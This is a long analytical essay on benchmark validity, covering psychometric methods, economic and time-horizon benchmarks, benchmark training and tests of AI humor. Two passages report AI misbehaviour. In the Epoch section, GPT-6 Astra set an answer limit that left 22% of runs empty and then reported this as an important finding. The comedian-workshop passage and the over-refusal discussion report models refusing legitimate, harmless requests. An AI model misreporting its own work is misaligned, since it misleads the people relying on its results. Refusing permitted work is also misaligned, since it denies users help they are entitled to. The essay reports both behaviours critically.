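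The method of measurement also affected the correlations. Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for race and gender. The average correlation between race and gender scores from the same benchmark was .72 higher than that between gender scores from different benchmarks. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the researchers estimated how much a shared concept and a shared format each add to the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was .275 for format and .138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether a benchmark used an AI judge, the format coefficient rose to .526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero.

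These coefficients probably overstate the role of format. In this analysis, only refusal benchmarks used an AI judge, and all but one of them did. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks resemble each other more than they resemble refusal benchmarks, and the coefficients therefore attribute part of this pattern to format. The one exception is more informative. It was a refusal benchmark with multiple-choice answers, and it ranked the models much as other multiple-choice benchmarks did, not as the other refusal benchmarks did. But this could be because recognizing a safe answer is a different ability from refusing. Settling the matter would require testing each ability in every format, as Campbell and Fiske recommended.

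Tests of over-refusal show that benchmarks can distinguish one trait from another. A model that refused every request would get full marks on a refusal benchmark, so researchers created over-refusal benchmarks, on which a model loses points for refusing harmless requests. Models that did better on one kind tended to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −.42, even though AI judges graded nearly all of these tests. This suggests that both kinds partly measure general caution, which raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. Still, the over-refusal benchmarks detect a fault that the older tests missed, as their designers intended.

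Desai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Weak agreement among safety benchmarks may mean that the tests are poor, or that a word like "bias" covers several things that have no reason to correlate. Their concepts are broad, and they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Their results may also change with newer models, since the strongest models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the best of late 2026. But eight of their nine main results held separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and the ninth was in the same direction with a wider margin of error.

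### Item response theory

Rankings leave out which questions each model got right, but item response theory uses this information. Researchers estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, choosing the values that best explain the right and wrong answers. In the one-parameter version, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Other versions add a number for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, or for the chance of guessing correctly.

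Desai and colleagues used the one-parameter version to test whether explaining the answers on two benchmarks requires two abilities. They fitted it once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, then compared how well each fit predicted answers they had held back. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 in reasoning and 0 in knowledge. On questions of difficulty 1, its predicted scores with separate abilities are 73% for reasoning and 27% for knowledge. A single ability would be fitted at around 1, which gives a predicted score of 50% for both. If separate abilities don't improve the predictions, the answers provide no evidence that the benchmarks measure different things.

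The researchers judged the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using a separate ability for each benchmark, rather than a single shared one, raised this figure by an average of .011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, less than the .016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The largest gain was .062, for refusal paired with over-refusal. Part of that gain probably arises because a single ability in this version can't raise one score while lowering the other.

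The two methods sometimes disagree, because models can rank similarly on two tests for different reasons. Rankings on the multiple-choice refusal benchmark correlated .50 with rankings on law-school admission test questions, which suggests that the tests have much in common. But assuming separate abilities improved predictions for this pair by .030, about as much as for a typical pair of safety benchmarks.

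### Factor analysis and the size of a model

Factor analysis usually starts from whole test scores. It assumes that a few hidden quantities, called factors, explain why scores go together:

score = (loading₁ × factor₁) + (loading₂ × factor₂) + … + error

A test's *loading* on a factor is how strongly the test depends on that factor. If two tests load .8 and .7 on one factor and have nothing else in common, they should correlate .8 × .7 = .56. In *exploratory* factor analysis, a program finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and a researcher then names each factor based on which tests load on it. In *confirmatory* factor analysis, the researcher specifies beforehand which tests load on which factor, so the data can contradict the theory.

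*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac tried to explain the scores of 591 language models with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which Freiesleben favors. They could not get an acceptable fit with that theory, but a combination of a general factor and one narrower factor did fit. The general factor, which they called "artificial general ability", accounted for 65.6% of the variation. An earlier study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues found three factors, the most important of which correlated .70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters.

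Kearns suspected that such factors are mostly size in disguise. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* therefore lets size affect each ability directly:

ability = *w* × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Here *w* is the effect of size on that ability, so each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount. Kearns also made the relation between ability and score S-shaped, because scores can't rise above 100% and seldom fall far below the level of guessing. The data were the results of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how much of the variation common to several sets each of the main factors explained:

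| Version | Largest factor | Next largest | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, without size | 72% | 16% | small |
| S-shaped, with size (the structured capabilities model) | 41% | 36% | 14% |
| S-shaped, without size | 41% | 37% | 14% |

Kearns concludes that including size shows the dominant general factor to be an illusion. The table doesn't support this, because the S-shaped version breaks up the dominant factor equally well without size. The change in the curve seems to have broken it up. Including size improved two measures that penalize a statistical model for complexity but made the other measures of fit slightly worse.

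Kearns also used the estimated abilities to predict scores on a set of puzzles left out of the analysis. The structured model had an average error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the main rival method, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = .64). A formula based on size alone did much worse, with an error of 3.561. The factors, whatever they are, therefore contain useful information that size does not.

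A simpler calculation also indicates that size explains some of the agreement between tests, but not most of it. The average correlation between the 19 sets was .64, and it was still .48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict.

### BenchMIRT

*BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), combines the two approaches by letting each question depend on several abilities at once. Ai2 used the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. The program found two main dimensions that matched safety and general reasoning, even though it had no data on which benchmark each question came from. The same two dimensions appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

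BBQ scores again tracked reasoning more than safety. Agreement between two quite different methods makes this result more convincing than either study alone. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Models that reasoned better got lower safety scores on it, because the score counts a failure to supply dangerous knowledge as a success.

Analyzing single questions also shows when a benchmark measures more than one thing. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Its questions on topics such as phishing emails tracked safety much more closely than its requests for copyrighted song lyrics did. In WildJailbreak, harmful prompts tracked safety, but harmless prompts that test for over-refusal tracked general reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with Desai and colleagues' results, in which a leading over-refusal benchmark had much more in common with other over-refusal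 tests than with reasoning. The results may differ because the single-question analysis had only two dimensions, which left no room for over-refusal as a third.

The dimensions such a program finds depend on which benchmarks researchers include. Ai2 included reasoning and safety benchmarks and found reasoning and safety dimensions. If it had also included forty tests of humor, it might have found a humor dimension. Naming the dimensions also takes human judgment. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, found that a single dimension could not explain the scores, but its exploratory analysis did not reveal what the additional dimensions were.

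### Models are not a population like people

Psychologists developed these methods for large samples of people, who are not designed and are mostly unrelated to one another. Kearns gives three reasons to doubt that language models are a population in the same sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, the set of available models changes quickly, and size strongly affects most scores. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, add that AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers and far more questions than human exams, and that models' abilities may be clustered. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that language models do not meet the assumptions of factor analysis.

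Researchers may mistake a common cause for a common ability. Across cities, the number of dentists correlates with the number of pizzerias because big cities have more of both. Similarly, a model with more parameters and training data may be better at both chemistry and limericks, even if it uses entirely different mechanisms for them. If two scores each correlate .80 with size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate .80 × .80 = .64 with each other, which is the average correlation Kearns found.

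Size can't be the whole explanation in Kearns's data. A correlation of .80 would mean that size explained 64% of the variation in each score, but it explained between 12% and 52%. Developers also choose the training data, and Kearns had no measure of its quality or quantity, which could easily raise many scores together. Many of the models are also closely related. The 4,576 models on the leaderboard Kearns used had only 64 distinct architectures.

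Desai and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families of models, so that ten versions of one model did not count as ten independent cases. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a panel of 114 models chosen so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at .8 or higher. These precautions reduce double counting, but they don't help if every developer trains on much the same text from the internet.

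People's test scores can also have common causes. Good schools and good health may improve both vocabulary and arithmetic, and psychologists still find it useful to know that the two scores correlate. Someone who only wants to predict the next model's scores doesn't need to know why they correlate, as long as developers build that model much as they built earlier ones.

Experiments would give a better answer to anyone who does need to know. Researchers could train one model further on negotiation alone, then give it all four tests in the invented example. If both negotiation scores rose and both planning scores stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the negotiation and planning tests measure separate abilities, however strongly their scores correlate across models.

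The choice of models also affects how strong the correlations are. Campbell and Fiske warned that correlations shrink when the people in a sample are too much alike. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* makes a similar point about questions, which must vary enough in difficulty to reveal differences between test-takers. Suppose two tests correlate .80 across models of every size. Among leading models whose scores on one of the tests vary only 30% as much, the correlation would fall to about .37, even if the relation between the tests were the same. Desai and colleagues' sample included very weak models, which tends to raise correlations. A forecaster comparing the five best models should expect their rankings to agree much less from test to test.

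### What a general factor says about one ability

Suppose a negotiation benchmark loads .80 on a general factor, which explains 64% of the variation in its scores. If a new model is one standard deviation above average on the general factor, the best guess is that it will be 0.8 standard deviations above average in negotiation. The variation that the factor doesn't explain has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, so the 95% range runs from about 0.4 below average to 2.0 above. A forecaster with no direct evidence about negotiation should start from general progress, but allow for a model that is excellent overall and mediocre at negotiating.

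A general factor also doesn't show how good the models are. Correlations stay the same if every score falls by the same amount. Models could rank in the same order on mathematics and on comedy even if the best of them proved famous theorems and none was funny. To forecast when AI will match professional comedians, a forecaster needs to know how far the models are from that standard and how fast they are improving.

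The factor can also weaken as developers change what they train models to do. Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check automatically, so developers may improve those skills much faster than humor or tact. Models that score the same on one test can already score very differently on a related one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small tied on ARC-AGI-1, but one scored 28 times as high as the other on ARC-AGI-3.

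If a benchmark measures little besides the general factor, a question about it is mostly about general progress, whatever its title. This affects how much credit a forecaster deserves for being right. Suppose someone forecasts scores on ten benchmarks, and their errors have an average correlation of 0.64. By a standard formula, the ten forecasts contain about as much independent information as 1.5 unrelated forecasts (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.64)).

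## Whether scores predict performance outside the test

A set of benchmarks can correlate with one another as a theory predicts and still be a poor guide to how well a system will do a job. *Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts performance that matters, either later or outside the test. For example, a company that has tried eight AI purchasing agents could measure it by comparing their benchmark scores with the money each one saved over the next six months. The result depends on which outcome the company picks, because the same scores might predict savings well but not how many suppliers stay.

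Forecasters most need evidence about whether scores predict performance outside the test, because they seldom care about a test for its own sake. This evidence is also the scarcest, because collecting it takes time and money, and by the end of a six-month trial the developer has usually released a better model.

### What economic benchmarks add

Some benchmarks try to get closer to the outcome by using tasks from paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, covers tasks from a wide range of jobs in the American economy. Louis Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether four such "economic" benchmarks measure anything that general test scores don't. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026, on which 96 model configurations had scores on all four and on eight other benchmarks. (A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting.)

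For the structural test, Zhu first removed the part of each score that a model's release date could predict, much as Kearns had removed the effect of size, and then ran a factor analysis. By a rule Zhu had set beforehand, the data supported only one factor, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own.

Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden economic scores. Three factors explained 81%, and the typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, so the benchmarks contain some information that a single average misses.

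The two results conflict less than they seem to. A second factor has to stand out clearly from what random data would produce, which is hard with only 96 configurations, while even a slight improvement in prediction can be statistically clear. The three factors also improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specifically economic. Their advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although these methods were less accurate overall.

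Forecasters estimating a missing benchmark score should rely on the predictive test and use several factors, or just the average, which is nearly as good. The structural test gives no support to the claim that models have a separate "economic ability". Neither test is enough for a forecast about paid work, because both use only leaderboard scores, and Zhu predicted each economic benchmark partly from the other three.

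Zhu also found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Researchers testing predictive validity therefore have to account for time, since benchmark scores and companies' spending on AI could both rise over time for unrelated reasons. A fairer test is to compare models released at about the same time and see whether those with higher scores also do better work.

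### Rankings and levels

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. Much of his explanation is that benchmarks are more reliable for comparing two models than for measuring how good either one is.

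The classic evidence is a replication of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar collected new test images by following the original procedure. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. A gain of one point on the old images went with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new ones, so the more accurate models lost slightly less. The latest models should have lost the most if years of tuning had merely fitted them to quirks of the old images.

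A forecast of the first model to pass 75% would have been right or wrong depending on which set of images the question named, but a forecast that one design would beat another would usually have been right on both sets. Zhu cites a more recent case, a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

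Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that scores roughly rank models, but that nobody knows whether going from 60% to 70% is as large an improvement in ability as going from 70% to 80%. Without a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts, we can't tell whether AI progress is speeding up or stalling. This is a good objection to reading much into the shape of a score curve. It matters less for questions about a threshold that people care about for its own sake, such as whether a client would pay for the work.

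Even rankings can change when the test covers different work. The ImageNet models all did one task on similar pictures, but language models do many tasks, and a single index averages over them. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, while Fable led 167 to 164 on the software engineering version.

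### Grading AI on real work

By early 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, but the economic effects of AI were still modest. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own job, and all three attempts failed. One agent rebuilt the web page for a complex economic model, but its version lacked some features and made very different predictions from the original. Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task, so better elicitation might have helped.

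Epoch then built a larger test, and in October it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that an employee who handed in such work would have to redo it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models.

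*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index.

This evidence comes from only 11 tasks at one employer, though. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average gap over 11 tasks is 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. An observed gap of 17 points is then probably real, but the true gap could easily be 5 or 30. The models might also rank differently on another employer's tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but rates it poor at software engineering.

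Epoch also drops tasks that AI has mastered. It removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This keeps the test focused on what AI still can't do, but the average score will understate progress over time.

The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance projects, from architecture to video animation, and asks human evaluators whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* counts 240 projects. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Parity with experts on GDPval was a correct sign that success on such projects would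 soon rise, but anyone who took it to mean that AI could do half of all freelance projects greatly overestimated the success rate.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability in hours of human work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first time skilled people on each task. For each AI agent, they then fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* hours is

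1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

Here *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *h* is 4 hours and *k* is 0.6, the agent should succeed on about 77% of one-hour tasks, and its 80% time horizon is about 48 minutes. This is item response theory with the time a task takes humans in place of its difficulty.

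A two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours or can do everything a person can do in that time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often read METR's graph as a forecast of when AI will replace knowledge workers. That reading depends on what Kane calls extrapolation, the step from the test to the real world. The tasks on the graph come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, have clear goals, and can be scored automatically. The people METR timed were also new to each task, whereas an experienced employee would already know the project and finish sooner.

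METR has tested in two ways whether scores predict performance outside the test. Its researchers rated tasks for "messiness" on 16 features, such as whether a mistake can be undone and whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but they improved about as fast on them as on cleaner ones. In 2025, METR also compared automatic with human grading. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of 18 tasks from public software projects, but none of its code was good enough for the projects to adopt without changes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that in later METR research, human maintainers rejected half of the code that had passed the tests of SWE-bench. These results show both the scoring problem and the extrapolation problem, because the tests check that the code works, while maintainers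 also want it to be readable and to follow the project's conventions.

If outside performance is lower than test performance but grows at the same rate, the forecaster only has to add a delay. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of METR-style horizons at 80% success with data from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the companies define a task or a success. Without correcting for those differences, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of a year and a half at one doubling every 3.6 months.

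Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. If that is right, the delay gets longer every month, and the trend on the test is a poor guide to the trend at work. Five months of data from one company is too little to settle this, but it is the most important evidence for anyone who uses the graph to forecast employment.

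The time horizons themselves are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

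One forecast shows how this uncertainty affects the scoring of predictions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January forecast had been much too conservative. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the best public models at up to 27 hours. Cotra's original guess now looks good, but METR had added new and harder tasks in the meantime, so the 27-hour figure doesn't measure quite what she forecast.

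Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks with checkable answers. They also tried tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a forecaster can't assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon in programming has a similar horizon in research judgment.

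### How validity limits an update

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that a new system can run a company's purchasing without supervision. The system then passes a purchasing benchmark. A system with the ability would pass 90% of the time, and one without it would pass 30% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the pass raises the forecaster's probability to 50%. If the benchmark has shortcuts that let systems without the ability pass 60% of the time, the same pass raises the probability only to 33%. The table shows how the result changes with the pass rate of systems that lack the ability:

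| Pass rate without the ability | Probability of the ability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 4% |
| 30% | 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 33% | 8% |
| 90% | 25% | 25% |

Shortcuts weaken the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. Even if systems without the ability pass 60% of the time, a failure is still evidence that a system lacks the ability, as long as elicitation is good enough that systems with it pass 90% of the time.

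Forecasters usually don't know how common shortcuts are. Someone who thinks 30% and 60% are equally likely should use the average, 45%, which gives a probability of 40% after a pass. Investigating how common shortcuts are is often more useful than waiting for another score. A second benchmark with the same pass rates would raise the probability from 50% to 75% if its errors were independent of the first one's. But if the same shortcut works on both, so that every system that passes one also passes the other, a second pass leaves the probability at 50%.

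### When developers train toward a benchmark

Past correlations between scores and performance outside the test may not last, because developers can see the benchmarks and train for them. Suppose a score is the sum of a model's ability and its practice on that kind of test, that the two are independent, and that ability has a standard deviation of 1 across models. If practice has a standard deviation of 0.3, scores correlate with ability at 1/√(1 + 0.3²), or about .96. If some developers then give their models much more practice and others don't, so that the standard deviation of practice rises to 1, the correlation falls to 1/√2, or about .71. The added practice also raises average scores, even if no model's ability has changed.

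Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* uses "benchmaxxing" to describe developers pursuing high scores while their models lag in the abilities the tests are meant to measure. Few studies have tried to measure this practice. In one of the better ones, from 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt compared older and newer language models whose developers had used similar amounts of computing power. The newer models did better on two popular benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of grade-school mathematics. But when the researchers gave all the models the same extra training on relevant problems, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. The newer models' developers may, without cheating, have trained them on more material that resembled the tests.

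Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, so a forecaster who applied the faster rate to humor or diplomacy could be far too optimistic.

Training for a test can also produce the ability it is meant to measure. A student who practices essays for an exam may become a better writer, though one who memorizes a model essay won't. ImageNet is the best evidence that years of competition over one test needn't ruin it, since the gains carried over to new pictures. Mathematics is an even stronger case, because developers spent years training models on problems with checkable answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol then proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had no answer key.

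Whether training improves a general ability or only a test score probably depends largely on how varied the training problems are. A model that practices on a few hundred similar puzzles can learn patterns specific to those puzzles, but it is hard to succeed on hundreds of thousands of varied problems without learning something general. A forecaster can check for narrow learning by comparing a model's gains on a famous benchmark with its gains on newer or private tests of the same ability. If a new model gains 15 points on the famous benchmark and 2 on a private one of similar difficulty, most of the 15-point gain probably came from practice on similar problems.

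## Testing for humor

Human reaction is the only criterion for humor. If nobody in a room finds a joke funny, it isn't funny to that room, whatever a theory of humor predicts. People came to trust thermometers over their sense of touch, but no instrument can show that an audience is wrong about a joke. The criterion is awkward because two people can react to the same joke in opposite ways without either being wrong.

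### Four abilities called humor

The word "humor" covers at least four constructs. *Recognizing* a joke means noticing that something is meant to be funny and distinguishing good jokes from weak ones. *Explaining* a joke means saying why it is funny. *Writing* a joke means producing a new one that people rate as funny. *Being funny with a particular audience over time* means repeatedly amusing the same people with new material that suits them.

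A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A magazine editor may be able to pick the best caption out of thousands but not write one, and someone who gives a very funny wedding speech may rarely be funny in conversation. The sense of humor section of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test turned out to measure mostly reading comprehension, so a good score on recognizing jokes may be weak evidence that someone can make people laugh.

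### Early tests of language models

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. Editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, turned 14 years of this contest into three tasks. In the matching task, a system sees five finalists and picks the one that belongs to the cartoon. In the ranking task, it picks the better of two captions for the same cartoon, where "better" means the choice of either the editors or a large crowd of online raters. In the third task it explains the joke. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the first two:

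| Task | Guessing | Model that saw only the captions | Best model that saw the cartoon | GPT-4 with a written description | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 20.0 | 19.4 | 62.3 | 84.5 | 94.0 |
| Ranking, crowd's choice | 50.0 | 59.4 | 60.3 | 73.3 | 83.7 |
| Ranking, editors' choice | 50.0 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 64.6 |

The human figures come from only three people, two of whom wrote the paper. Even so, in the bottom row, a model that never saw the cartoons predicted the editors' choices as well as people who had seen them. Good wording may well be part of what makes a caption funny, but success on this version of the task can't show that a system connects the joke with the picture. Success on the matching task can show this, because the captions alone were no help there.

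On the explanation task, human judges preferred an explanation by one of the researchers to GPT-4's in 68% of comparisons. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and one of them says that he isn't a big fan of modern architecture. GPT-4's explanation treated the hole as the modern architecture.

Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, tested joke writing by asking ChatGPT roughly a thousand times for a joke, each time in a new conversation. Of the 1,008 jokes they received, 909 were identical to one of 25 jokes, all of which were already on the internet. The joke about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field" appeared 140 times. When ChatGPT altered a joke, it sometimes lost the point. It combined a joke about a man who freezes his money to get cold hard cash with one about a man who puts his watch in a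 blender to make time fly, and produced a joke about a man who puts his money in a blender to make time fly.

A year later, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) objected in *How funny is ChatGPT?* that such a vague request invites stale answers. They gave 105 Americans and ChatGPT 3.5 the same nine prompts, such as naming a lesser-known room in the White House. Another 200 people rated the answers from 0 to 6 without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2.63 and the humans' averaged 2.20. Of the three types of task, ChatGPT did worst on one where it beat 63% of the human writers, and best on describing something terrible, such as a friend's singing, where it beat 87%.

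Gorenz and Schwarz then compared ChatGPT with professionals. They showed it 50 headlines from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and asked for 20 new ones in the same style. Students' ratings averaged 2.49 for the professional headlines and 2.37 for ChatGPT's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for *The Onion*'s advantage, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.04 to 0.28 points, so the professionals could be slightly funnier or no funnier.

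Professional comedians who used the tools themselves were less impressed. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) ran three-hour workshops with 20 comedians, who spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard. The comedians gave the tools an average score of 54.6 on an index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. Most took no pride in what they produced. A common complaint was that the output was bland, and the paper compares it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Participants also complained that the models refused to write material about some minority groups, including material that comedians from those groups would perform about themselves.

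The sample probably favored AI, since all 20 participants already used it in their work. But no audience heard the material, so the workshops tested whether the models help professionals write something they would want to perform. That is a much stricter standard than beating an amateur's average rating. All four studies could be right about the construct each one measured.

### Where newer models stand

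Models have improved most clearly at recognizing jokes. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), OpenAI's o3 matched captions to cartoons more accurately than any other model, although the paper notes that such models may have seen more *New Yorker* material in training. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) describes a model trained on human preferences to rank captions. On pairs of captions from 50 contests, it did only slightly worse than Bob Mankoff, the former *New Yorker* cartoon editor who created the magazine's caption contest.

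Models do worse on humor tests that don't involve captions. In *From Punchlines to Predictions*, Romanowski, Valois and Fukui (2025) gave models transcripts of stand-up comedy and asked them to pick out the funny parts. Accuracy was only around 50%. Part of this failure may be due to the test, because a transcript lacks the pauses and tone of voice that cue a live audience to laugh.

There is less evidence on whether models can explain jokes. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) tested eight models on jokes ranging from traditional puns to topical humor. The models had particular trouble with puns on words that sound alike but are spelled differently, probably because they learn from written text. Old jokes also make explanation look easier than it is, since a model's training data may contain many explanations of the scarecrow joke. A better test includes jokes that have been altered so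 they no longer work. Jentzsch and Kersting found that ChatGPT explained real jokes accurately but invented explanations for jokes that had no point.

For writing, the most informative recent study is about *oogiri*, a Japanese game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. One prompt asks for the words of a taxi driver who has awakened, and one answer is an offer to make the traffic jam "disappear". Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, collected human answers to 200 prompts from two websites where users vote, and had three models answer the same prompts. Four native speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4. Two of the models also acted as judges in the results below:

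| Answer | Human raters | GPT-4.1 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes on the website | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 |
| Human, winning answer to a *different* prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 |

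Human raters found all three models' answers funnier than the worst human answers and a little less funny than the average ones. The gap between Gemini and the average human answer is 0.11 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.07, so it could be due to chance. People also rated each answer on five other qualities. The one that correlated most strongly with funniness was how easily they could relate to the answer, which the researchers call empathy. The models trailed the best human answers by more on empathy than on novelty.

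The models that Sakabe and colleagues tested date from spring 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. The results are therefore closer to a minimum for current ability than to an estimate of it, though humor may have improved more slowly than mathematics or programming.

Evidence is scarcest on whether an AI can be funny with an audience over time. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Human, Funnier*, built an AI stand-up act that jokes about being an AI. In studies with 32 audience members, people found it funnier than an ordinary GPT chatbot. These studies help show which AI act works better, but they don't compare either act with a human comedian or show whether anyone would come back for a second performance.

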